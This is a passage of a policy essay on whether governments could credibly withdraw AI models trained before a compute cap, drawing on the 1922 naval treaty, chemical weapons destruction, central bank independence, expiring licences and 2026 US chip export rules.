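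Russia and the United States, the two large owners of chemical weapons, both missed the 2007 deadline and then the treaty's last permitted extension, to April 2012. Russia finished in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, eleven years after the extension ended. Destruction was slow because burning or neutralising old shells full of nerve agent is dangerous. People who lived near the American depots also objected to incinerators, so Congress had the army develop other methods for two of the sites. Wanting to keep the weapons had little to do with the delays. The American programme cost taxpayers roughly $40 billion, and other governments helped to pay for Russia's destruction plants.

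The United States wanted to get rid of much of its stockpile anyway. In 1985, more than a decade before the convention took effect, Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of it because the weapons were old and some were leaking. Both countries also kept nuclear and conventional forces that could do more damage. No member of the public used the weapons, and no company depended on them for income as an AI developer depends on its model.

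A country can destroy all the weapons it declares and still keep others. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, but inspectors later found gaps in its declaration and concluded that its forces had kept using them. A government that agreed to delete its most capable models could hide a copy much more easily than Syria could hide a stock of nerve agent.

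### Scrapping battleships by name

The naval treaty of 1922, one of the MIRI draft's precedents, is the closest of these cases to a compute cap because it limited the size of warships and dealt with large ships that already existed. The limits applied mainly to capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster but less heavily armoured battlecruisers.

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by listing the ships that the United States, Britain and Japan should scrap. He also proposed a ten-year halt to building capital ships and a 5:5:3 ratio between the three countries' fleets. In a telegram to his ambassador in Tokyo, published by the State Department as *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he described the choice as "either competition in production or stopping where we are".

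The final treaty leaves little room for interpretation. The UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) lists every capital ship that each country could keep, with its tonnage. The United States could keep 18, the British Empire 22 and Japan 10. These three countries had to dispose of all their others, finished or not, and a second list names nearly all of these. A country had six months from the treaty taking effect to make each condemned ship unfit for war by removing its guns, ammunition and other listed parts, and eighteen months to sink it, break it up or convert it into a target for gunnery practice.

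Most of the condemned ships in service were old, but many of the unfinished ones would have been among the most powerful in the world. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, reports in *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that the United States had already spent $332 million on fifteen ships still under construction. He seems to include two that the United States was eventually allowed to complete, since the treaty lists thirteen. Britain gave up twenty existing ships, including the battlecruiser *New Zealand*, which New Zealanders had paid for as a gift. By December 1922, eight months before the treaty took effect, Japan had stopped work on four ships and partly dismantled eleven, according to a despatch reported in Papers Past's *Naval Armaments*.

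No one paid the governments for their ships, but they saved what they would have spent on the next ones. Salmond calls the treaty's main purpose financial. Britain had been preparing to build four ships at about £10 million each, and new ships started to become outdated as soon as a rival built better ones. The treaty also let each government recover a little of what it had spent by converting two condemned ships into aircraft carriers. An AI developer would save much less by giving up a finished model, but would save a great deal if a cap spared it from training an even larger one to keep up with its rivals.

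The treaty also limited improvements to the ships that survived. A navy could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against torpedoes and aircraft to each ship, but the three largest navies could not fit bigger guns or thicker side armour. The MIRI draft similarly sets a lower limit for further training of older models.

### The battleship *Mutsu*

The Japanese battleship *Mutsu* nearly caused the agreement to fail. Japan began building it in June 1918 and launched it in May 1920. A newly launched ship still needs much of its equipment and joins the fleet only when the navy commissions it. Japan commissioned *Mutsu* on 24 October 1921, nineteen days before the conference opened.

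Hughes had planned to let each of the three navies keep one recently completed ship, which for Japan was *Nagato*. He listed its sister ship, *Mutsu*, for scrapping, and in his opening speech he classed it as launched but not finished. Japanese newspapers replied that *Mutsu* belonged with the finished ships because the navy had already commissioned it, according to a press report of 19 November in the collection of the National Library of New Zealand. The two sides used different tests, and a navy can formally commission a ship that still needs work. Navy General Board, a naval history website, still counts *Mutsu* among the ships that were under construction when the conference met.

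The Japanese public felt strongly about the ship, which schoolchildren had donated money to help build. The Japanese delegation refused to give it up, and by 30 November the talks were deadlocked. Hughes then met privately with the heads of the British and Japanese delegations, Arthur Balfour and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo.

They argued about quality as well as numbers. Navies had learned from the Battle of Jutland in 1916 how to protect large ships better, so a "post-Jutland" ship was worth more than an older one of the same size. With *Nagato* and *Mutsu*, Japan would have two post-Jutland ships, while the United States would have one and Britain would have *Hood*, which its builders had partly redesigned after the battle. Hughes told the others on 12 December that if Japan kept *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would both have to build.

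The next day he proposed that the United States should complete two battleships. Balfour answered that Britain had nothing comparable under construction and asked for two ships of a very large new design. Kato had no instructions from Tokyo but said he was personally willing to take the risk of agreeing. Hughes objected that such large ships would upset the balance between Britain and the United States. After two more sessions on 14 December, Balfour accepted a limit of 35,000 tons per ship and agreed to scrap four older ones in exchange.

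| Country | Modern ships gained | Older ships given up in return |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | *Mutsu* | *Settsu* |
| United States | *Colorado* and *West Virginia*, both under construction | *Delaware* and *North Dakota* |
| Britain | Two new ships of up to 35,000 tons each | *King George V*, *Ajax*, *Centurion* and *Thunderer* |

The official announcement of 15 December, printed in the National Library of New Zealand's *Smaller Navies*, named *Washington* as the second American ship and listed both as about 90% complete. Navy General Board notes that the Americans later chose to finish *West Virginia* instead because they had spent more money on it. They sank *Washington*, although it was well on the way to completion.

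The final agreement therefore allowed five more modern battleships than Hughes had first proposed. It allowed fewer ships in total, since the three countries gave up seven old ones, but it undermined the planned ten-year pause in building. Britain began two new battleships just after agreeing to stop. In May 1922 a member of parliament asked whether their construction could wait a year. Austen Chamberlain replied that Britain had been ready to accept the original American plan, but that after Japan insisted on *Mutsu* it had "no alternative" but to build (Hansard, 1922).

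Japan kept *Mutsu* because it was finished, or close enough for Japan to claim that it was. Japanese ships that were plainly unfinished were not treated the same way. The equivalent dispute for AI would be over when a model counts as trained. A developer could release an early version the week before a cap and describe the remaining months of training as improvements to an existing product. The MIRI draft limits that training, but another agreement might not. A government that wants to avoid the dispute would need to define completion before anyone has a model at stake.

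Exempting one party can also lead to exemptions for others. If a treaty let one country keep a model far above the limit, others might demand to train models equal to it, and the cap would begin with new training runs that nobody had wanted to allow.

The case is weaker evidence about racing. Japan began *Mutsu* more than three years before the conference, so it was not building the ship to beat a treaty, and it isn't clear whether the navy hurried the last few weeks. According to Navy General Board, historians agree that Britain formalised its orders for four very large ships a few weeks before the conference purely to have something to bargain with. The Treasury never intended to pay for them, but the conference still counted their tonnage among Britain's sacrifices. AI companies or governments could likewise announce enormous training runs to gain a bargaining chip.

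Hughes's formula for the ratio also rewarded building. He based it on existing strength, including work already done on unfinished ships. According to the press report of 19 November, a half-finished ship counted as half a ship. He told Tokyo that on this basis Japan deserved nearer 5 than 6 for every 10 American ships, so 6 was generous. Nobody could exploit the rule after he announced it, because the building had already happened. But if a future AI treaty allocates computing power in proportion to what each country already has, and people expect this, they will build as many data centres as they can beforehand.

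### Comparing the six cases

| Case | Who bore the cost | Were the owners paid? | Did people expect an exemption? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 2024–26 | ByteDance, which lost control, and the public during the delay if the security risk was real | Yes, by the buyers | Probably | No enforcement for a year, then a sale |
| E-cigarettes, 2016–25 | Teenagers who became addicted, and small firms refused permission | No | Probably, once deadlines began to move | Juul stayed on sale and won approval |
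| Italian amnesties, 1985–2003 | Neighbours and local taxpayers | No, they paid the state | Increasingly | Most applicants could keep their buildings |
| Naval treaty, 1922 | Taxpayers and shipyard workers | No, but governments saved on future ships | Mainly Japan, for one ship | Carried out, with five additions |
| Australian guns, 1996–97 | Taxpayers, and owners who valued their guns above the price | Yes | They had little time to | Carried out |
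| Chemical weapons, 1997–2023 | Taxpayers | No, though Russia received aid | Probably not | Carried out, eleven years late |

Six cases can't establish why governments follow through or back down, though they can cast doubt on simple explanations. The cases differ in dozens of ways, and anyone who picks cases after learning how they ended can find a pattern in them. They also leave out the most effective threats, which deterred people from the start, leaving nothing to remove.

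Compensation is one such explanation. Australia paid its gun owners, but the naval powers destroyed their ships, and the owners of chemical weapons their stockpiles, without being paid. Payment may matter more when the owners are private. Of the four cases with private owners (TikTok, e-cigarettes, Italy and Australia), only in Australia did the government both pay the owners and remove what they owned. ByteDance gave up control of TikTok's American business only in return for payment from the buyers.

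Mutual sacrifice fits the battleships and the chemical weapons, because each country could give up its own while watching its rivals do the same. It can't explain Australia, which acted alone. It also made exempting *Mutsu* more damaging to the agreement, because whenever one navy got an exemption, the others claimed their own.

The number of users explains the outcomes better. Hardly anyone outside the armed forces depended on battleships or nerve gas shells, whereas a TikTok ban would have affected more than half of all Americans, and Italian families would have lost their homes to demolition. Australia doesn't fit well here too, because removing several hundred thousand guns angered many owners. But those owners were a minority, and the public wanted the guns gone. The balance between those who would lose from removal and those who demand it may matter more than the number of users alone.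 Many people would lose from the removal of a widely used AI model, and perhaps few would demand it until something went badly wrong.

Governments backed down on TikTok and Juul even though both had good substitutes. TikTok's users could have watched short videos on Instagram or YouTube, and the FDA had approved a competitor of Juul's in 2021. But in all three cases where governments followed through, owners kept something that did much the same job: a bolt-action rifle, the rest of a fleet, or other kinds of weapon. A substitute may therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

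Visibility explains even less about whether governments follow through. Many illegal houses still stand on Italian beaches, where anyone can see them, yet Australia collected hundreds of thousands of guns, which are easy to hide. Visibility matters most between countries, where each wants proof that the others have disarmed before it gives up its own weapons.

Warning time might explain some of the difference. Hughes named the ships on the first day of the conference, and Australia's governments agreed on their ban within two weeks, so owners had little chance to acquire more or to organise. ByteDance had nine months before its first deadline, and e-cigarette makers had years. The chemical weapons states also had plenty of warning, but they had largely lost interest in keeping the weapons. Developers facing a compute cap would probably have months of notice, and they would very much want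 to keep their models.

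## Can law, delegation or reputation bind a government to its threat?

The navies scrapped their battleships and Australia collected its guns largely because their governments still wanted to when the time came. A government that expects to waver needs a way to bind itself in advance. Economists have studied this problem most closely for inflation. They have suggested handing the decision to someone less likely to give in, writing it into law, or relying on the government's concern for its reputation.

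### A regulator that minds more than the government does

Suppose workers and employers agree on wages for the coming year, expecting prices to barely rise. The government can then create jobs for a while by letting prices rise faster than expected, because wages are worth less and firms can afford to hire more people. But workers foresee this and ask for higher wages from the start, so the country ends up with higher inflation and no increase in jobs.

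Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, suggested appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. Workers know that this person will resist the temptation to inflate, so they settle for smaller wage rises. But after an unexpected shock, such as a jump in the price of oil, this central banker will do too little to protect jobs. Rogoff therefore concluded that the ideal appointee gives inflation a large but limited extra weight.

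A similar appointment could work for a compute cap. In the earlier example with five developers, the government exempts all five models because withdrawing them would avert harm of only 10 and deprive users of benefits worth 15. A regulator that gave the harm more than one and a half times as much weight as the government does would withdraw them, so nobody would gain by racing. A regulator that gave it ten times as much weight would also deter the race, but it would even withdraw a model that did harm of only 0.2 and gave users benefits worth 1.

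Central banks provide most of the evidence on whether delegation works. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s found that countries with more independent central banks tended to have lower inflation. Many governments then gave their central banks more independence, and average inflation in industrial economies fell from 8% a year in 1975–85 to about 2% in the late 1990s. Independence may not have been the cause, because voters who hate inflation may both demand an independent central bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. Legal independence also doesn't always prevent political pressure. On average, about a tenth of central banks face such pressure, and inflation tends to be higher where they do.

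A central bank can also build a reputation for keeping its commitments, because it sets interest rates several times a year and people can see whether it follows through. An AI regulator might face only one decision that mattered, and developers would have to guess beforehand what it would decide.

### Taking the power back

McCallum (1995) argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* that a government that can't commit itself to a policy can't commit itself to leaving its central bank alone either. Contracts between the two, he argued, "merely relocate" the problem. Similarly, a government that had delegated rollbacks to a regulator could still spare a popular AI model by replacing the regulator's head or abolishing the regulator.

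In *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, Rogoff took seriously the view that a central bank is a "mere veil" that the government will pull aside when it matters. He answered that changing the law takes time, because a legislature has to hold hearings and debates, and opponents can delay a vote. Delegation can therefore help even if the government can reverse it, as long as reversing it is slow.

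Delegation may work better for rollback than for controlling inflation. A central bank has to resist pressure for decades, whereas an AI regulator has to resist it only until the weights are deleted. After that, no vote can bring the model back, and the cap prevents anyone from training another. If the regulator can act within a month and abolishing it would take a year, it can have the weights deleted before it is abolished.

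But the delay depends on opponents who want to use it. Rogoff notes that if a legislature were unanimous about overruling the central bank, nobody would bother to stall. If an AI model had hundreds of millions of users, legislators might be nearly unanimous about blocking its rollback.

### Carbon agencies

Climate policy has the same problem, and economists have proposed the same solution. A government that promises a high carbon tax is tempted to cut it once firms have invested in clean technology, so firms invest too little. In *Credible carbon policy* (2003), Helm, Hepburn and Mash proposed giving control to an energy or carbon agency. In a companion paper, *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (2003), they argued that an official resembling Rogoff's central banker could achieve the outcome a government would choose if it could bind itself.

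Helm and colleagues described several versions of the agency, which McGregor, Swales and Winning summarise in *The Committee on Climate Change*. An agency with a good reputation could pursue society's goals. One without a reputation might get a single policy tool, or a mandate that puts more weight on emissions than society does. The weakest version could only monitor the government and make recommendations. Helm and colleagues thought Britain would most likely choose this version, and that it would "not be wholly convincing".

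In 2008 Britain created the Committee on Climate Change, which advises ministers on emissions targets and reports on whether they are meeting them. McGregor and colleagues call it the "inverse" of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. The Bank's committee chooses the interest rate to meet an inflation target set by the government, whereas the climate committee helps to choose the target and leaves ministers to decide how to meet it. A similar body for AI could report that a model trained above the compute cap was still running, but could not shut it down.

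The European Union considered a stronger agency after the price of its emission permits fell from €30 in January 2008 to below €5 five years later. For *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy*, Grosjean, Acworth and colleagues (2014) interviewed 23 experts about the market, and most of them agreed on two structural problems, political uncertainty and a lack of credibility. Grosjean and colleagues thought an independent authority might help but could lack democratic legitimacy or come under industry's influence. The economist Ottmar Edenhofer pointed out in Stiftung Mercator's *Why a European carbon central bank* that an authority with real discretion would also have required a change to the EU treaties.

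Neither Britain nor the EU gave an agency control over the carbon price, so Helm and colleagues' proposal remains largely untested. McGregor and colleagues think governments are unlikely to delegate such decisions, because serious emissions cuts may require large and unpopular increases in fuel prices. Switching off a popular AI model would be at least as unpopular as raising fuel prices.

### What an AI regulator would need

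A regulator charged only with enforcing the cap would have the simple job of establishing how much computation went into a model and when, and ordering the owner to withdraw any model that broke the rule. It would have no duty to consider economic growth or users' convenience, which makes it a crude version of Rogoff's central banker. The public could easily see whether it had done its job. It would need the power to issue the order itself, because if it could only recommend withdrawal, a minister would still make the decision.

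The regulator would also need money that politicians could not easily cut off. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its budget from the Federal Reserve, so it does not depend on a yearly vote in Congress. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024, but in 2025 Congress lowered the limit on what the bureau could draw by nearly half. Fees from AI companies could also fund the regulator, but if most of the fees came from a few large developers, it would have some reason to keep them in business.

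Secure tenure is now hard to provide in the United States. Rogoff suggested giving central bankers long terms so that they would care about the later effects of their decisions, and a legislature could do the same for an AI regulator. But on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress may not prevent the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the decision overruled a 1935 precedent that courts had at first applied broadly to multi-member boards. Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that Chief Justice Roberts described the commission's tasks as the very essence of executing the law. Enforcing a compute cap would probably count as the same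 kind of task.

HR Dive reports that the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, partly because of a "long tradition" of independent monetary policy. A new AI regulator would have no such tradition. Even the Federal Reserve's position is not settled. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls the Federal Reserve ruling a narrow one about whether the administration had let the governor Lisa Cook argue her case before dismissing her.

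Presidential control could make rollback either more or less likely. A president who wanted a model withdrawn could dismiss an official who delayed, and the order against Fable 5 shows how fast the executive can act. But a developer would then have to guess the wishes of whoever was president when the cap took effect, and delegation was supposed to remove that uncertainty.

The government's own use of AI creates another problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* lists the ability to refuse to finance the government's budget among the things that make a central bank independent. The equivalent for an AI regulator would be the ability to withdraw a model that the army or the tax office relied on. A law that let ministers exempt models for official use would leave the developer with a large customer and a reason to rush to train models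 before the cap.

The regulator should also control the evidence. McGregor and colleagues recall that in 2008 the British Home Office published knife crime figures early, against the advice of the independent statistics office, and later apologised. A ministry that wanted to spare a model could similarly release a favourable estimate of its size before the regulator had checked it. The regulator would need to see the developer's training records and employ people who could interpret them. Many people with that expertise work for AI developers, and McGregor and colleagues warn that regular contact can make a regulator more sympathetic to the industry it supervises.

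### Writing the threat into statute

If a government has only threatened to roll back models, it exempts a model by doing nothing. An automatic trigger would make rollback the default. The law could make it an offence, from the day the cap takes effect, to run any model that a developer trained above the limit after the announcement, and could apply the same penalty to cloud companies that host such a model. The ban would apply without a minister's order, and anyone who wanted an exemption would have to persuade the government to grant one.

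The European Commission favoured an automatic reserve over a carbon central bank for the EU's permit market, and the EU adopted it. The reserve, which began operating in 2019, takes permits off the market by formula when there are too many. Lawmakers had already changed the formula by then, doubling the rate at which the reserve would absorb surplus permits in its first years. This change made the rule stricter, but they could have weakened it by the same procedure.

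A legislature could also require a supermajority, such as two thirds of each chamber, to exempt a model. In most countries a later legislature could repeal that requirement by an ordinary majority. Only a constitutional amendment would reliably prevent this, and few countries would amend their constitution for a compute cap. In the United States the filibuster and the presidential veto, which make any new law harder to pass, may do more than a supermajority requirement to block an exemption.

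None of this helps if the executive declines to enforce the law. The TikTok ban also took effect automatically, but the executive did not enforce it for a year. Congress could give private parties the right to sue. Since 1970 the Clean Air Act has allowed citizens to sue polluters directly, and to sue the Environmental Protection Agency when it fails to take an action over which it has no discretion. American courts usually refuse to review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, so a rollback statute would have to require the regulator to act by a certain date.

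A plaintiff in an American federal court must normally show that it was harmed itself. A competitor that kept to the cap and lost customers to a pre-cap model should find this easier than a member of the public worried about AI. It would also have the money and the motive to sue. But if every large developer had raced to train models before the cap, there might be no such competitor.

Lawsuits have a mixed record of forcing governments to act. Health groups won their case against the FDA over e-cigarettes, but Juul's products stayed on the market. In Britain the High Court ruled in 2022 and again in 2024 that the government's plans for meeting its carbon targets were unlawful. Ministers had to write better plans, but they did not have to take specific action such as closing a power station. A rollback order is more specific than a plan, so a court could enforce it more easily. But the developer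 can also go to court, and the delay may be enough for it to avoid the rollback.

### Europe's grace period for older models

The EU's AI Act already contains a rule for existing models. Its duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2025, and Article 111(3) gives companies until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they had put on the market before the duties began. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force in July 2026, appears to have left the 2027 deadline unchanged. It mainly postponed the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring.

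A developer can comply by the end of the grace period without giving up the model. The duties are mostly to keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, but it does not ban training such a model.

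The European Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but there is little sign that anyone expects it to do so in August 2027. Under its July 2025 guidelines, companies need not retrain an old model where this is impossible, and may leave gaps in the account of its training data if filling them would be disproportionately difficult, provided they explain why. Many of these older models will also be obsolete by August 2027. OpenAI, for example, has already retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

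The cut-off did not obviously cause a race either. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days too late to get the extra two years to comply. The extra time was probably not worth much, since the Commission could not fine companies over newer models until August 2026 and the duties were manageable. A developer would gain far more by finishing a model before a compute cap took effect. The European case therefore shows how a legislature treats existing models when it can easily accommodate them, but it is little help in predicting what a legislature would do about a model that its developer could not bring into compliance.

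### Keeping a promise for the sake of the next one

A government might also carry out its threat because it wants to protect its reputation. In *Rules, discretion and reputation in a model of monetary policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) considered a government that people trust to keep inflation low until it breaks its word. They then expect high inflation for a time and set their wages accordingly. The government must therefore weigh the gain from surprising people today against the loss while they distrust it.

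Suppose a rollback would cost the government 3 now, compared with exempting the model. Carrying it out would convince developers that the government means what it says, and this deterrence is worth 1 in each later period. Let δ be the discount factor, meaning the value today of receiving 1 in the next period. The future benefit is then worth

δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ).

The reputation is worth at least 3 only if δ is at least 0.75. At 0.9 it is worth 9, so the government follows through. At 0.7 it is worth about 2.3, so the government exempts the model.

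Elections lower ministers' discount factor. Suppose each period lasts a year, and ministers value next year at 95% of this year but care about it only if they are still in office. If they have a 75% chance of staying in office each year, their discount factor is 0.95 × 0.75, or about 0.71, which is slightly too low for reputation to bind them to the threat.

The calculation also assumes that there will always be another developer to deter. If the government imposes a cap only once, the cap will already be in force when it decides about rollback, and there may be no later race for its reputation to prevent. With three more races to come, the reputation would be worth at most 3 in the example, and less if the government discounted the future at all.

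Even if the government has to decide on several occasions whether to carry out its threat, reputation may not make the threat credible if everyone knows which occasion is the last. The government would have no reputation to protect then, so it would exempt the model. It would therefore gain nothing by being tough on the occasion before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first. The threat can still be credible if people are unsure what the government cares about. In some of the economic models that Rogoff reviews, a central bank resists inflation so that people will keep suspecting that it cares only about keeping inflation low. A government could likewise withdraw the first AI models to look like one that would always do so.

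A government could give itself more chances to build a reputation by lowering the cap in stages, since developers might race to train models before each reduction. It could also rely on its reputation in other areas. Rogoff suggests that a government may be able to commit itself further by linking one rule to many others, so that breaking one casts doubt on them all. He also thinks simple rules work best, because people can tell when the government has broken them. Unlike a limit in FLOP, a promise to withdraw "dangerous" models is not simple in this sense.

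Rogoff considers reputation fragile because the same economic model usually allows many outcomes, including one in which nobody ever trusts the government and it has no reason to earn their trust. McCallum is more optimistic, arguing that a central bank without any binding device need not give in to the temptation to inflate, since nothing forces it to. A government could likewise withdraw an AI model simply because it had said it would. But developers would need some reason to expect that, and a government that has never imposed a cap can't give them much.

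### Anthropic's promise to pause

One of the best-known promises by an AI company was Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for what it was building. The company made this commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, and dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

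Anthropic argued that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because companies with weaker safeguards would continue development and set its pace. It had also hoped that governments would introduce similar requirements for everyone, but the American government had made competitiveness its priority instead.

These arguments are reasonable, but a critic could have made the first one in 2023. Competition was the most predictable reason to want to abandon the pledge, much as users' reliance is the most predictable reason to want to abandon a rollback. The political change was harder to foresee. Anthropic could also revise the policy by itself, without owing compensation to anyone outside the company. One company's decision about its own business is limited evidence about governments, but it suggests that a sincere and well-publicised promise may be broken once keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

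*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the kind of binding safety agreement described earlier, in which either the other developer or an outside institution can slow down a developer that cheats. Some developers in the model promise safety and never intend to provide it, so the penalty has to deter cheating. But Anthropic cancelled its own promise, which the model doesn't allow developers to do. A law could prevent developers from cancelling and bind their competitors too, provided that developers expected the government to enforce it.

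### Leaving room to correct a mistake

A government that binds itself may regret it. The cap might turn out to be far too low, or a model that the law requires it to roll back might prove harmless and very useful. *Credible commitment in carbon policy* (Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski, 2012) describes this as a trade-off in which investors gain confidence but the government loses the ability to respond to new information.

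Writing the exceptions into the law only partly solves the problem. Rogoff doubts that anyone drafting a law can imagine every kind of shock. A long list of precise exceptions also becomes so complicated that only the government can tell whether it is following its own rule.

Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, proposed letting the government override its central banker if it accepts a penalty for doing so. For small disturbances, overriding isn't worth the penalty, so the central banker can keep inflation low and people expect this. In an emergency, the government would accept the penalty. The central banker knows this and gives way just enough to avoid being overruled, so the government may never have to use its power.

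Britain's Treasury can instruct the Bank of England on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but the instruction lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. McGregor and colleagues noted in 2010 that no government had ever used this power. They suggest the Bank's committee may have anticipated its use. During the financial crisis the committee cut interest rates to 0.5%, and it later took steps to support the economy that raised the risk of missing its inflation target. This is roughly what Lohmann's theory predicts, although a sensible committee might have done the same without any threat of being overruled.

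The five-developer example shows roughly how burdensome an exemption should be for the government. When all five race, the government gains 5 by exempting them, because users avoid a loss of 15 and the public suffers harm of 10. If the exemption procedure imposes a burden of 3 on the government, in time and embarrassment, it will still grant the exemption, and all five developers can safely race. A burden of 6 is enough to prevent the exemption. Now suppose the cap was a mistake and the five models are harmless. Exempting them gains 15, so the government accepts the burden of 6 and corrects its error. It would not accept that burden to save one harmless model whose withdrawal meant a loss of only 1 for users. The commitment's downside in this example is that users would lose that model unnecessarily.

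AI developers can exploit such a procedure by giving their models away to schools and hospitals, which makes an exemption more valuable. Lohmann's theory has no equivalent, because its emergencies come from outside, like an oil shock, and nobody causes one to trigger the override. If users came to lose 25 from a withdrawal instead of 15, the government would gain 15 by exempting five dangerous models, as much as it gained from sparing five harmless ones in the previous case. A fixed cost of granting exemptions would therefore prevent both or neither. The law should allow an exemption only for new evidence about danger, and not because users rely on the model.

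A burdensome exemption procedure might begin with the model switched off, so that delay would hurt the developer asking for the exemption. Independent testers would publish their evidence that the model was safer than the legislature had assumed. Members of both chambers would then vote by name, and the exemption would expire after a few months unless they renewed it by another vote. The burden must fall on the politicians who grant the exemption, since a burden on the applicant alone would not stop a government that wanted to say yes.

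If evidence shows that the cap is too low, the legislature should raise it for everyone instead of exempting one model. Developers that obeyed the cap could then train models of the same size, and the one that raced would keep only its head start. This would correct the mistake without giving the racing developer the lasting advantage that made racing attractive.

The government also has to decide when to destroy the weights. Deleting them immediately would make a wrongful withdrawal permanent, so a court or the regulator might hold a sealed copy while the developer appeals. But while that copy exists, the developer can hope to get the model back, and the model's users have a reason to keep lobbying.

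## Can licences, bonds and levies replace a bare threat?

A law or an independent regulator can make a government more likely to withdraw a model, but an official may still have to switch off a service that people use. Licences can make withdrawal the default, so that it happens if the official does nothing. Bonds and levies make the developer pay for keeping its model.

In the earlier race example, the developer spends 3 on training, earns 1 before any withdrawal and earns another 9 if it keeps the model. It therefore gains 7 from racing if it keeps the model and loses 2 if the model is rolled back. A bare threat deters racing only if the developer puts the chance of rollback above 7/9, or about 78%.

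### Licences that run out

Suppose nobody may run a model above the limit without a licence, and each licence lasts six months. The regulator can then withdraw a model by letting its licence expire. To keep the model in service, somebody in government has to sign a new licence.

An expiring licence helps when officials can't agree. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that officials will agree to withdraw its model, a 20% chance that they will agree to keep it, and a 50% chance that they will reach no agreement. Under a bare threat, the model keeps running if they deadlock, so the chance of rollback is 30%. Under an expiring licence, deadlock ends the service, which raises the chance to 80%. That is just enough to deter a developer acting alone, but deterring one that would lose 2 by letting a rival get ahead takes 82%.

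The licence cannot stop a government from renewing it if the whole government wants to keep the model. If the developer thought there was a 40% chance of such agreement, it would race under either system. The chance might be much higher if the model had hundreds of millions of users.

Short licences may also reduce the harm of withdrawal. A hospital that knows its supplier's licence ends in June has a reason to keep a second supplier ready. But it will probably stop worrying after three or four routine renewals, as e-cigarette makers could after the FDA had moved its deadline a few times. A law could set a final date after which no pre-cap model may hold a licence, though a legislature could move that date too.

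In the United States, a licence could also outlast its expiry date. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, a licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while the agency is considering a timely and complete renewal application. A developer that applied on time could keep running its model for as long as the regulator took to decide. Export controls are largely exempt from the act, but a law on AI models would have to exclude the provision expressly to prevent this.

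### The chip-rental rule of November 2026

The United States recently made existing users of AI chips dependent on a new licence. Chinese companies can't freely buy the most advanced American chips, but many rent them in data centres abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, estimates that rented chips provide roughly a fifth of China's AI computing power and a third of the power it can use for the most advanced training.

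On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office involved in the suspension of Fable 5, filed a rule restricting remote access to advanced chips. The rule took effect three days later. It requires suppliers to obtain a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. ChinaTalk puts the threshold at roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already exceeded it must obtain a licence within 90 days "or face future export restrictions", according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

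The permission to continue runs out on 17 February 2027 if BIS does nothing. The law firm AnJie Broad's commentary *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026) stresses that a data centre must hold the licence by then, not just have applied for it.

The rule affected business before BIS had refused anyone a licence under it. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to four countries, according to a Financial Times report carried as CNA's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia*. Some bankers stopped issuing about $500 million of credit for a project meant to serve ByteDance. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to those four countries and Brazil, so the 90-day deadline may explain only part of these reactions. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) advises lenders to consider licensing risks when deciding whether to finance a data centre. If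 banks treated a licence to run a large AI model in the same way, a developer might find it harder to borrow for a race.

It is much less clear what will happen in February. An executive at a cloud provider complained that the deadline was approaching and nobody knew how to apply. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition these licences would give relief from. WilmerHale also doubts that BIS has legal authority for the whole rule, since BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access and Congress hasn't passed that bill. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". The stated penalty concerns future exports, so it may not worry a data centre that already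 has all the chips it needs, though AnJie Broad thinks fines and blacklisting are also possible.

BIS can also approve requests. It will decide case by case, and ChinaTalk notes that the rule lists no factors for it to consider. By May 2026 BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 somewhat older chips to companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). There is also an exemption for computing power used only to recommend products or content. A broad reading of it could cover many chips, because DayOne, which runs the two largest sites in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69% of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance.

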